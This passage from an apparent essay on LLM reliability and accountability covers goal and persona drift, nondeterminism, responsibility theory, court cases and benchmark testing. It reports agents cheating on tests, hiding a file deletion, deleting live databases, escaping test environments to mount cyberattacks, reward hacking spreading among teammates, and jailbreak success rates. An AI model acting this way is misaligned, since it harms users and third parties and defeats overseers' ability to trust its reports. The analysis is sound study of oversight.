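Several of the newer models continued GPT-4o-mini's drift when they took over from it partway through and could see what it had done. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments. In another experiment, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions after 15 steps, and Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. A long record of pursuing one goal makes a model more likely to keep pursuing it, even after its instructions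 change.

A more explicit system prompt helped some models, especially GPT-5-mini. An operator could also give a new agent the goal and the current state of the work without the full history, although Menon and colleagues did not test this. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) warns that different failures need different repairs. The goal may be missing from an agent's later context, or it may still be there but the model has lost track of what it refers to. If an agent has to refund one of five orders, repeating "refund the order" doesn't identify which one.

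### Slipping out of character

Conversations can change a model's manner as well as its accuracy. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer questions in the roles of up to 275 characters, including consultants, ghosts and pirates, and recorded the models' internal activity. The characters differed most in how closely they resembled the models' usual helpful assistant. The researchers subtracted the average activity for the other characters from the average for the assistant. The result was a direction, the "assistant axis", along which they could measure how far any reply was from the usual character.

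They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed in character when they helped with code or writing, but drifted out of it in conversations that resembled therapy and in discussions about whether AI is conscious. In one of these discussions, the simulated user mentioned that family members were worried, and Qwen 3 32B replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

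The latest user message predicted well where the next reply would fall on the axis, which suggests that the drift came more from the user's messages than from the models themselves. In one conversation, Qwen played a dealer in inside information and gave unethical advice, but a series of ordinary practical questions brought it back to its usual range. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs.

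To hold models in character, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis. If h is the network's activity at some layer, v is the direction of the axis (with length one) and τ is the minimum, the software replaces h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

If τ is 5 and the activity measures 7 along the axis, the minimum in the formula is 0 and nothing changes. If the activity measures 3, the formula adds 2 in the direction of the assistant. On prompts that used role-play to get harmful answers, this "activation capping" reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in the two models with reported results, with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

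This method is promising because it acts on the drift itself and doesn't depend on a user noticing it. But many harmful replies remained, and none of the models tested was among the most capable. The method also requires access to a model's internals, so a city that rents a chatbot would have to ask the supplier to apply it.

### The same prompt twice

Most variation between runs comes from sampling. Setting the temperature to zero removes that randomness, but the same prompt often still gets different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen model gave 80 different replies when prompted 1,000 times at temperature zero with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

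The differences begin with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits but still round, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly change the result. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that change can affect which one the model ranks higher, and the rest of the reply builds on that token.

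Thinking Machines Lab found that the order in which a chip adds numbers varies mainly because the server's batch size, the number of requests it processes together, varies. The chip divides its sums differently for different batch sizes, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. A common explanation is that the order varies because the chip's many processors finish at unpredictable times, but the lab found that running the same calculation again on the same data gives exactly the same result.

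The researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of the sums no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. The first version of the fix slowed a test from 26 seconds to 55, and an improved version took 42. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% fall in a server's output when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, and suggests that this slowdown may be why companies mostly use the method for debugging and verification.

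Repeatable answers are becoming easier to get. SGLang, a program for running LLMs on servers, offers them as an option, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports two training runs with identical results. *CoRun* (2026) proposes a method with less overhead that schedules and pads requests to keep the calculations consistent. Answers can also vary without batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time and studied the differences that arise when a server reuses stored calculations from an earlier prompt.

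Investigators who rerun a prompt with small changes learn more when answers are repeatable, because any difference must then come from the change. Repeatability also matters for fairness, since two tenants who send the same message should not get different rankings because one wrote at a busy time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that an agent may succeed every time but through different actions, which makes its work harder to audit. A consistent model can still be wrong, for example if it always tells people who want to wash their car to walk to the car wash.

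### Is drift a reason to call LLMs ungovernable?

Arvan worries that a model could pass every test and later begin to misbehave. The cases of drift here give that argument little support, because each was an engineering problem that an organisation could have prevented or corrected. GPT-4o's flattery was present before its release, and a suitable test could have found it. Engineers traced Claude Code's decline to particular changes and reversed them. Varying answers at temperature zero seemed mysterious until someone worked out the arithmetic behind them.

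How models behave over long conversations and tasks is less well understood, and the remedies are only partial. This supports the complaint that nobody can guarantee how a model will behave after twenty edits. Users can still limit the damage by dividing the work into shorter pieces and checking each one. Delegating the work makes little sense when checking it takes as much effort as doing it.

Drift is also a problem of control, because the organisation that relies on a model is often not the one that changes it. A city could require its supplier to give notice of any change to the model or the system prompt, and to keep the old version available while the city repeats its tests. Those tests should include whole conversations in which tenants explain their problems bit by bit, and enough cases to distinguish a real decline from chance.

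The city shouldn't count on users to notice problems that the tests miss. Programmers who use Claude Code every day could tell that it had become forgetful, and some posted examples that others could reproduce. A tenant who asks a housing chatbot one question a year can't know that it would have given a better answer last month.

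## Who answers for what a model says?

Suppose a city's housing chatbot tells a tenant that the city will replace her boiler for free, and a month later she gets a bill. If a clerk had made that promise, she could ask the clerk to justify it, and the city might have to honour it. Several critics argue that a chatbot cannot take the clerk's place, however accurate it is, because nobody can hold it to what it says.

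### What an assertion commits a speaker to

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom argues that to assert something is to make a commitment. A clerk who tells a tenant that the boiler is free must defend that claim if someone challenges it, and entitles the tenant to rely on it. If the tenant repeats the claim and a neighbour doubts it, she can refer the neighbour to the clerk, who must then give a reason, such as a clause in the lease, or withdraw the claim. Brandom thinks that people in a conversation keep track of what each speaker is committed to and whether they are entitled to it, which he calls "deontic scorekeeping" ("deontic" means concerning duties).

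Brandom built on Sellars, who denied that a thermometer knows the temperature. A parrot may reliably squawk "That's red" at red things, but on Brandom's view it asserts nothing, because it doesn't grasp what follows from the remark or what would count against it. LLMs do much better. An LLM can infer that a tenant with a free boiler shouldn't pay the bill, and it can look for the clause that would settle the matter. But a speaker who commits to a claim must also defend or withdraw it later, in front of other people, even when the claim has become inconvenient.

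*Deontic Scorekeeping, Commitment Laundering, and the Ring of Gyges*, an essay that the blogger Elliot Milco describes as tentative, applies Brandom's idea to LLMs. People could fall out of the scorekeeping game by refusing to be bound by anything they say, by lacking a stable enough identity to be bound, or by forgetting each new commitment. Milco thinks an LLM most resembles someone who insists on making commitments but has no stable self to keep them.

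Milco worries most about what this does to an office. An employee has an LLM write a long report, finds that it is right, and checks the next one less carefully. Colleagues trust the reports because they trust the employee. Eventually the organisation relies on claims that nobody has defended or even read, which Milco calls "commitment laundering". If a colleague challenges a figure, the employee can only point to the LLM, which leaves nobody to defend the figure.

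This could happen even if LLMs were capable of commitment, and the employee can prevent it by reading the report and standing by it. Milco's point about identity is also weaker than it used to be, since some chatbots can now store notes about earlier conversations. A stored note such as "told the tenant that the boiler was free" would help a chatbot stay consistent, but the tenant would have nothing to enforce unless the city had agreed to honour what the chatbot says.

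### A speaker with nothing to lose

Deb Roy, a professor at MIT, writes in a February 2026 essay for The Atlantic, quoted by MIT News, that social sanctions, legal penalties and loss of reputation presuppose "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse" by its words. Roy finds no such agent in an LLM, which would explain why it has nothing at stake, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say.

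It is hard to say what one would punish. A bad answer leaves the model's weights unchanged, and they may be producing replies to thousands of other people at the same time. The conversation with the tenant ends when she closes the window. The chatbot's brand can lose its reputation, but the company that owns it bears that loss.

Engineers could perhaps make an LLM more like a continuous agent by giving it a permanent memory and a bank account. It could then pay a fine, which would compensate a victim just as effectively as a payment from an insurance fund. Whether the fine would deter the LLM depends on its training. A system trained to protect its balance might become more careful or better at hiding mistakes. A fine paid only from the LLM's account would also spare its owners, which was Bryson's objection to legal personhood for AI.

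*Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, an online essay, suggests why people easily overlook the difference between being able to reason and being responsible. Before LLMs, anything that could speak and reason could also be held responsible, so nobody had seen one without the other. People tested for responsibility by asking for reasons, which LLMs are good at giving. The essay adds that researchers make the confusion worse when they write that a model "wants" or "knows" something. Saying "the model wants to avoid the filter" may predict its behaviour well, but it also suggests that there is someone to blame.

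A commenter replied that such language is a useful metaphor, like the legs of a table, which nobody expects to walk. The commenter also compared an LLM to a person who is legally incompetent to take part in court proceedings, because an LLM cannot make amends, pay a penalty or give reliable testimony.

That comparison shows that, even before LLMs, some people could give reasons for their actions without being able to bear full responsibility for them. A nine-year-old in England may be able to explain exactly why she broke a window, but she is below the age of criminal responsibility. Societies have long made parents, guardians or schools answer for some of what such people do. The essay is right that giving reasons doesn't make an LLM responsible, but the problem of finding someone else to answer is less new than it suggests.

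### Attributability, answerability and accountability

The philosopher David Shoemaker argued in 2011 that "responsible" covers three things. Conduct is attributable to a person if it expresses their character or what they care about. They are answerable for it if they can say what they saw as the reasons for it. They are accountable if others can fairly demand better treatment from them and blame them for falling short, which requires that they can appreciate such demands. A psychopath might act cruelly in character and give clear reasons for it, yet be unable to see why anyone else's suffering should matter. Shoemaker thinks such a person could be responsible in some of these ways without being accountable.

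An LLM meets the condition for attributability, at least in a thin sense, because it has tendencies that persist across prompts. For example, the flattery that OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o came from the model's training rather than from any one user's prompt. Engineers need to distinguish between these two sources to know what to fix. But Shoemaker's own condition is about what someone cares about, and it is disputed whether an LLM cares about anything.

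Answerability is harder to assess. An LLM can always give reasons, and they may be good, but it is answerable only if they are the reasons behind its answer. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, a model's explanation was only slightly more useful than an outsider's explanation for predicting the model's next answer. On that evidence, LLMs are only slightly and unreliably answerable.

LLMs are further from accountability than from reasoning or explanation. An LLM can describe a tenant's grievance accurately and apologise for causing it, but she has no claim against it that anyone could enforce. Developers can correct its behaviour by retraining it, but this doesn't hold it to account, just as repairing a faulty lift doesn't hold the lift to account. Legal accountability requires less than Shoemaker does. A court can make a company pay without deciding whether the company appreciates moral demands,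 so companies are the obvious candidates to answer for their models.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. He thought people are responsible only if they know enough about the machine's behaviour and have enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it works, and the operator can follow the instructions. But if a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, neither may be able to predict what it will do. It would then be unfair to blame them, and the machine cannot take the blame either. Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" and thought societies would have to live with it or give up such machines.

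An LLM's weights don't change while people use it, but nobody wrote the rules they encode, so the argument still applies. Its weak point is the idea of control. The city doesn't control each sentence the chatbot produces, but it decided to let the chatbot answer questions about boilers and could have sent those questions to a clerk. Employers can't predict everything their employees will say either, yet the law often makes them pay for employees' mistakes at work. In many countries, manufacturers must pay for injuries from defective products even if they were careful.

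These rules settle who pays, but Matthias also asked who deserves blame. If a company tests its chatbot thoroughly and the chatbot still makes a mistake that no one could have expected, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Some kinds of responsibility gap may therefore be real, but the tenant doesn't have to pay for the mistake.

Negligence law is more awkward, because liability usually depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American law, predicts that AI developers will claim they could not, because the harm came about in a novel or obscure way. It argues that accepting this defence would misplace responsibility. That seems right in cases like those of Replit and PocketOS, where agents deleted live databases. A company that gives an agent the power to delete data can foresee that it may delete the wrong data, even if nobody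 could predict the exact command.

The gap is widest in criminal law. As Just Security explains, criminal liability generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, such as intent. In July 2026, two OpenAI models left their test environment and carried out cyberattacks that the developers had not anticipated. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) calls the legal question novel. A prosecutor would have to prove that someone who may have wanted only to run a test acted with intent, or at least serious recklessness.

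### Many hands

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argued in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that when many people contribute to a system, each may have done too little to seem responsible for its failure. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. The software had errors, but the manufacturer had also removed the hardware safeguards of earlier models, tested the machine inadequately and assured hospitals that overdoses were impossible.

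Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands" and identified three other barriers to accountability. People treat software bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. All of these now apply to LLMs, and "the model hallucinated" can work as an excuse much as "it was a bug" does.

Nissenbaum's remedies included explicit standards of care, so that people could tell a careless developer from an unlucky one, and strict liability, which makes producers pay for harm without proof of carelessness. These proposals imply that accountability is lost when institutions allow it. Matthias attributes the gap to how learning machines work, whereas the barriers Nissenbaum describes are mostly habits and contract terms that people could change.

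Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, make a similar argument about agents. They think the word "autonomous" does much to obscure who is responsible. Engineers call a system autonomous if it runs without a prompt at each step. For the philosopher Immanuel Kant, autonomy meant a rational being's ability to give itself moral laws, and so to be responsible. If a company blames a deleted database on its agent's autonomous behaviour, the word seems to explain the failure without identifying who decided what the agent could delete or who authorised its use.

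Medsker and Virmani also point out that "autonomous" systems often depend on data annotators, content moderators and junior operators, whose work customers never see. These workers may face liability when the system fails, although they had little say in how it was built. The person held accountable should therefore be someone who could have changed the outcome, not just anyone who was involved.

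Scott Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, is much less hopeful about existing institutions. AI companies and copyright holders disagree about whether copying text from the internet to train models is lawful, but both accept that the law applies. By contrast, Veitch argues that it is a category mistake to call the actions of trained LLM agents legal or illegal, because the agents are not legal persons and sanctions cannot motivate them. He calls this condition "a-legality".

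The same could be said of an escaped bull, but a court can ask whether the farmer kept the fence in repair without deciding whether the bull broke the law. Veitch's argument is stronger where no responsible person can be found. He cites research on agents that run on blockchains, are spread over many computers, and control their own funds. He also draws on Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who notes that large companies can move between jurisdictions more easily than regulators can follow them. Governments that buy AI systems for surveillance may have reasons to keep them secret. In such cases, enforcement can still fail even if the law specifies who is responsible.

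### Dividing up the duties

If we want to identify the responsible people before something goes wrong, each of them needs to know what they answer for. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for LLM applications and 12 laws, standards and guidance documents. They use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an actor, which has to explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. They then assign duties to each party according to what it controls.

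| Who answers | What they answer for | Records they should have |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer, and anyone who fine-tunes the model | Training data, the model's behaviour at release, later versions | Descriptions of the model, test reports, version history |
| Application developer | Prompts, document retrieval, filters, tools | Logs, reasons for design choices, sources retrieved |
| Deploying organisation | Where it uses the system, who may overrule it, audits and redress | Policies, named roles, incident and complaint records |
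| Professional user | Interpreting and checking the output | Reviews, corrections, sign-offs |

The tenant who asks about her boiler is not in the table because Chaturvedi and colleagues treat end users and other affected people as a forum to which the other parties must answer. She therefore doesn't share the blame for believing the chatbot. A clinician who uses an LLM to summarise a patient's notes is also a user, but has a professional duty to check the summary.

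Chaturvedi and colleagues think accountability most often breaks down between the organisation that uses a model and the company that developed it. The city can give orders to its own staff and set terms for its contractors, but it has no authority over the developer. It can only choose another model, negotiate a better contract or rely on regulation. If an update makes the chatbot worse, the city answers to tenants for a change it may not have known about.

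Reviewers can sign off on output without checking it, so Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest recording how often reviewers overrule the system and how long they take. If a clinician has approved 2,000 summaries without a correction, the model may be excellent or the clinician may not be checking, and the hospital should find out which.

There is little evidence that these arrangements work. Few of the studies tested whether human oversight catches harmful outputs or whether investigating incidents leads to lasting change, and most tests of oversight were simulations. The studies covered enforcement and redress least, and without these the table only lists duties. The scheme also assumes that a person sees each output before anyone acts on it. An agent can delete a database before anyone sees its output, so whoever deploys one has to limit its actions in advance and be able to undo them.

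### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him that he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page saying that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt booked, flew and applied, and Air Canada refused.

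In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its policy through its chatbot, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". Because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, the airline was responsible for it, as it was for any other page.

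Air Canada also pointed out that Moffatt could have found the right policy by following the link. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Chaturvedi and colleagues likewise put no such duty on end users.

The decision is often cited in discussions of LLMs, though the chatbot may not have been one. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. That makes the case more useful in one respect, because the tribunal could decide who answered for the statement without knowing how the software had produced it. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Moffatt could easily prove his case because he had kept a screenshot.

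### Invented citations

Lawyers are a clearer example of Brandom's commitments, because they make some of them explicit when they sign a court filing. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a filing that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. One of them, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes.

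Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 because they had kept defending the cases after the other side and the court questioned whether those cases existed. He saw nothing inherently improper in using AI for legal research. In Brandom's terms, the lawyers neither showed that they were entitled to their claim nor withdrew it. The judge did not have to decide whether ChatGPT had made an assertion, because the lawyers had made one themselves.

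This rule is clear, but courts still receive filings that contain material invented by AI. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of such cases, which grew from about 90 to 1,333 in the year to April 2026, according to Futurium's *Sullivan & Cromwell, 42 Citations, and the Layer Governance Can't Reach*. The increase partly reflects wider use of LLMs and perhaps closer checking by opponents and judges, and some of the filings came from people without lawyers. Still, the increase suggests that the threat of sanctions has not made everyone who files documents look up their citations.

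The Futurium post, by a contributor to this European Commission discussion site, focuses on the large law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. In April 2026, the firm sent a New York bankruptcy judge a list of 42 AI-generated errors in one of its filings, including invented citations and misquoted laws. The firm had an AI policy, compulsory training and a second stage of review, but opposing lawyers found the errors. The contributor concludes that rules outside the model can't reach the source of such failures, and promotes a project that changes the model's internal activity.

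The case doesn't support that conclusion. A model may be the source of an invented citation, but anyone can catch it by looking up the cited case, as the opposing lawyers did here. The firm's review apparently failed because people judged the citations by how they looked. A better model would produce fewer invented citations, but a firm could also require someone to open every cited case and record having done so. The court had no difficulty determining who was responsible for the filing.

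### The right to an explanation

Moffatt could see that he had received wrong information, but people turned down for credit or a job by an automated system often can't tell whether anything went wrong. A right to compensation is of little use to them without a right to find out how the decision was made.

The EU's general data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that the customer might not be able to pay. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula would not be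 enough.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their personal data would have changed the result. A company that uses an LLM to screen job applicants could find this out by rerunning an application with a different age. Dun & Bradstreet's system was not an LLM, but this approach does not depend on how a system works inside.

If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the ruling requires it to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the affected person's interest in an explanation. Veitch worries that trade secrecy shields AI systems from public review. Under this ruling it cannot do so automatically, although the person affected may still never see the information.

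The data protection right mainly covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes the final step, if the organisation bases them on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation itself must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so it could not meet this duty by forwarding an explanation generated by the model.

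People probably cannot rely on this right before December 2027, because Article 86 depends on the Annex III list, whose rules have been delayed. Chaturvedi and colleagues write that the Act's high-risk duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU changed the timetable in May, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the general start date and 2 December 2027 as the date for Annex III systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education and access to essential services among the fields affected.

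Medsker and Virmani see the postponement as part of a wider retreat, along with the EU's withdrawal of a proposed directive on AI liability that would have made it easier for victims to prove that a fault in an AI system had caused their loss. The retreat is only partial, because in 2024 the EU adopted a revised directive on defective products that treats software as a product. Its rules are due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers injuries and damaged property, but not purely financial losses like Moffatt's. Courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively hard to prove.

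### Conduct that people can scrutinise

Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, so developers should not make systems more capable if that makes them harder to scrutinise. They begin with the summer's incidents, including the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. In other incidents, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several businesses.

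*Moffatt* shows that some accountability needs very little scrutiny of this kind. The airline had published a false statement, the customer had a copy, and the tribunal did not need to know why the chatbot had produced it. Responsibility for the false police tip is harder to assign. A user might have asked for it, the developer's training might have made it likely, or an outsider might have planted an instruction in something the agent read. In each case a different person might be responsible, yet the text of the tip could be the same. Investigators would need a record of what the agent read and did, and some evidence of why.

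A criminal court would need still more, because it has to establish what the people involved knew and intended. Suppose a manager tells an agent to get a competitor's prices by tomorrow, and the agent breaks into the competitor's computers. If the agent reported its plan and the manager approved it, the case is fairly simple. If the agent left no readable trace of its plan, the manager can plausibly claim ignorance, even if they had hoped for this result. Agents that can't be monitored would therefore be especially useful to people who want something illegal done without ordering it.

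O'Keefe and Winter also work on "law-following AI", which means designing agents that obey the law even when their users would prefer otherwise (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, workshop report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). This might prevent some harms for which nobody could later be held accountable, but someone would still have to check that the agents were obeying the law.

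People also need to know whose system harmed them before they can demand an explanation or compensation. According to O'Keefe and Winter, OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May 2026, and independent researchers discovered this only months later. Until then, RubyGems could hardly have claimed anything from OpenAI, however strict the liability rules were.

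## Testing outputs and constraining them

A company that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes has a reason to find them before its customers do. It can test the chatbot on many questions to estimate how often it fails. It can also restrict what the chatbot can output, which can rule out a type of failure completely, though usually a narrower type than people would like.

### What a clean test record shows

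Suppose a city tries its housing chatbot on n questions and every answer is acceptable. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The city can reasonably exclude any failure rate at which this chance would be below 5%. The highest rate it can't exclude is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 10,000 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million uses.

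The true failure rate may be far lower, and a single failure among the 10,000 would raise the bound only to about 0.047%. But lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take three million trials without a failure. Whether the city needs that many depends on the kind of failure. It could tolerate a system that gives 300 tenants the wrong opening hours, but not one that tells them a smell of gas can wait until Monday.

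The bound also depends on the trials being independent. If the city's 10,000 trials are 100 questions asked 100 times each, they show a lot about how answers vary between runs but cover only 100 of the questions tenants might ask. Across the range of possible questions, the bound is nearer 3%.

The test questions also have to resemble the ones tenants ask. If 2% of tenants write in Polish and every test question was in English, the chatbot could pass every test and still fail all the Polish speakers. That would be 20,000 failures in a million uses, although the bound calculated from the tests was 300.

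Some users look for failures on purpose. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes contests in which people try to get past models' safeguards. In November's contest, they succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the hardest model to break and 11.4% against the easiest. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 1,000 times against the hardest model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A low average failure rate is therefore not very reassuring for a safeguard against biological weapons, where one success may be too many.

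### Contaminated benchmarks

Developers usually advertise scores on public benchmarks, which have their own problems. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was the standard test of coding for a time. Each problem comes from a real report of a bug or missing feature in one of 12 open-source projects. A model receives the report and the old code and writes a change. To pass, the changed code must succeed on hidden tests.

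OpenAI published the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that models had seen some of the answers during training, which is known as contamination. The company had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about the problems, and all three could reproduce the wording of some problems or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's identification number.

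Some of the hidden tests were also wrong. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem. A correct fix that used another name would fail, but a model that remembered the original fix would pass. Flaws like this increase the advantage a model gets from contamination, so a rising score may partly measure how well models remember the answers.

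OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks work properly, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. Such tests are particularly bad for anyone counting clean trials, because they increase the number of trials without adding much evidence.

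Agents can also find the answers while taking a test, as NIST, the American standards institute, has documented. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited a record of every attempt. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time. But 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions, so the models passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time.

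A city could avoid much of this by writing its own test questions from real tenants' messages, keeping the questions private, and having someone read a sample of the answers that passed. These tests would be of little use for comparing the chatbot with others, but the city mostly needs to know how well it handles tenants' questions.

### What the spread in cheating shows

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for the same reason. One of its 17 benchmarks measures "reward hacking", in which an agent passes a check without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

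The benchmark has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each version five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The figures are not very precise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank means little, but uncertainty of that size could not explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

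All these systems are LLMs, so the spread in their cheating rates is good evidence that predicting tokens does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating. Differences between models from the same developer support this. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often.

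It is less clear what the developers did to achieve this. They may have trained their models not to cheat, but a more capable model might also cheat less because it can do the job properly. Some models may recognise that they are being tested. Gray Swan also has a possible conflict of interest, since AI developers pay it for private evaluations. Faisal reports that the firm covers the cost of the public tests and has a written policy on such conflicts. A model that does well on one hazard may do badly on another. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read, and the ranking of developers on that test is quite different.

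Newer models don't always behave better, either. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a predecessor of the model that scored 0.8%. In simulated cybersecurity exercises with its safety filters turned off, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Separately, AISI uses an LLM to search records of agents' actions for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the LLM may miss some cases.

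Instructions also have a limited effect on behaviour. When Kouremetis added increasingly severe warnings against cheating, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating under the harshest warning, and four cheated more with a warning than without one. Some cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the computers that ran the test, so checking only for web searches would have exaggerated the improvement.

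Other agents can quickly undo an agent's good behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

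A company that tested such agents one at a time could collect thousands of clean trials and learn very little about how they would behave in a team. It would have to test whole teams, including some in which one agent has already cheated. Vaid's results also suggest that the company should remove rejected cheats from the shared record instead of just labelling them.

### Limits on form and links to sources

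Since no amount of testing can bring the bound to zero, developers also use restrictions whose effect doesn't depend on a model's good behaviour. The simplest works on the choice of the next token. Before picking one, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the others, so that an allowed token t gets

P′(t) = P(t) / (sum of P over all allowed tokens).

Constrained decoding limits which tokens a model can produce at each step. For example, a repair form might have a field that must contain either "urgent" or "routine". When the model reaches that field, it might give "urgent" a probability of 0.2, "routine" 0.1 and other words the remaining 0.7. Restricting the choice to the two permitted words raises "urgent" to about 0.67 and "routine" to about 0.33, and no other word can appear. A developer can enforce a whole document format in the same way by working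 out, after each token, which tokens could still lead to a valid document.

As long as the reply isn't cut off, the form is certain to be valid, and the program that reads it won't break. But the content may still be false. The restriction can also add errors, because a model that would have written "The tenant doesn't say" now has to choose between "urgent" and "routine". The form should therefore include "unknown" as an option so that the model can abstain. The same method can limit an agent to a list of permitted commands, although a permitted command can still do damage if the model runs it on the wrong file.

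With retrieval, the software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, adds them to the prompt, and has the model cite them. If the software only allows links to passages it retrieved, the model can't cite a document that doesn't exist, a mistake that has embarrassed several lawyers. The software can also check that any text in quotation marks appears word for word in the source.

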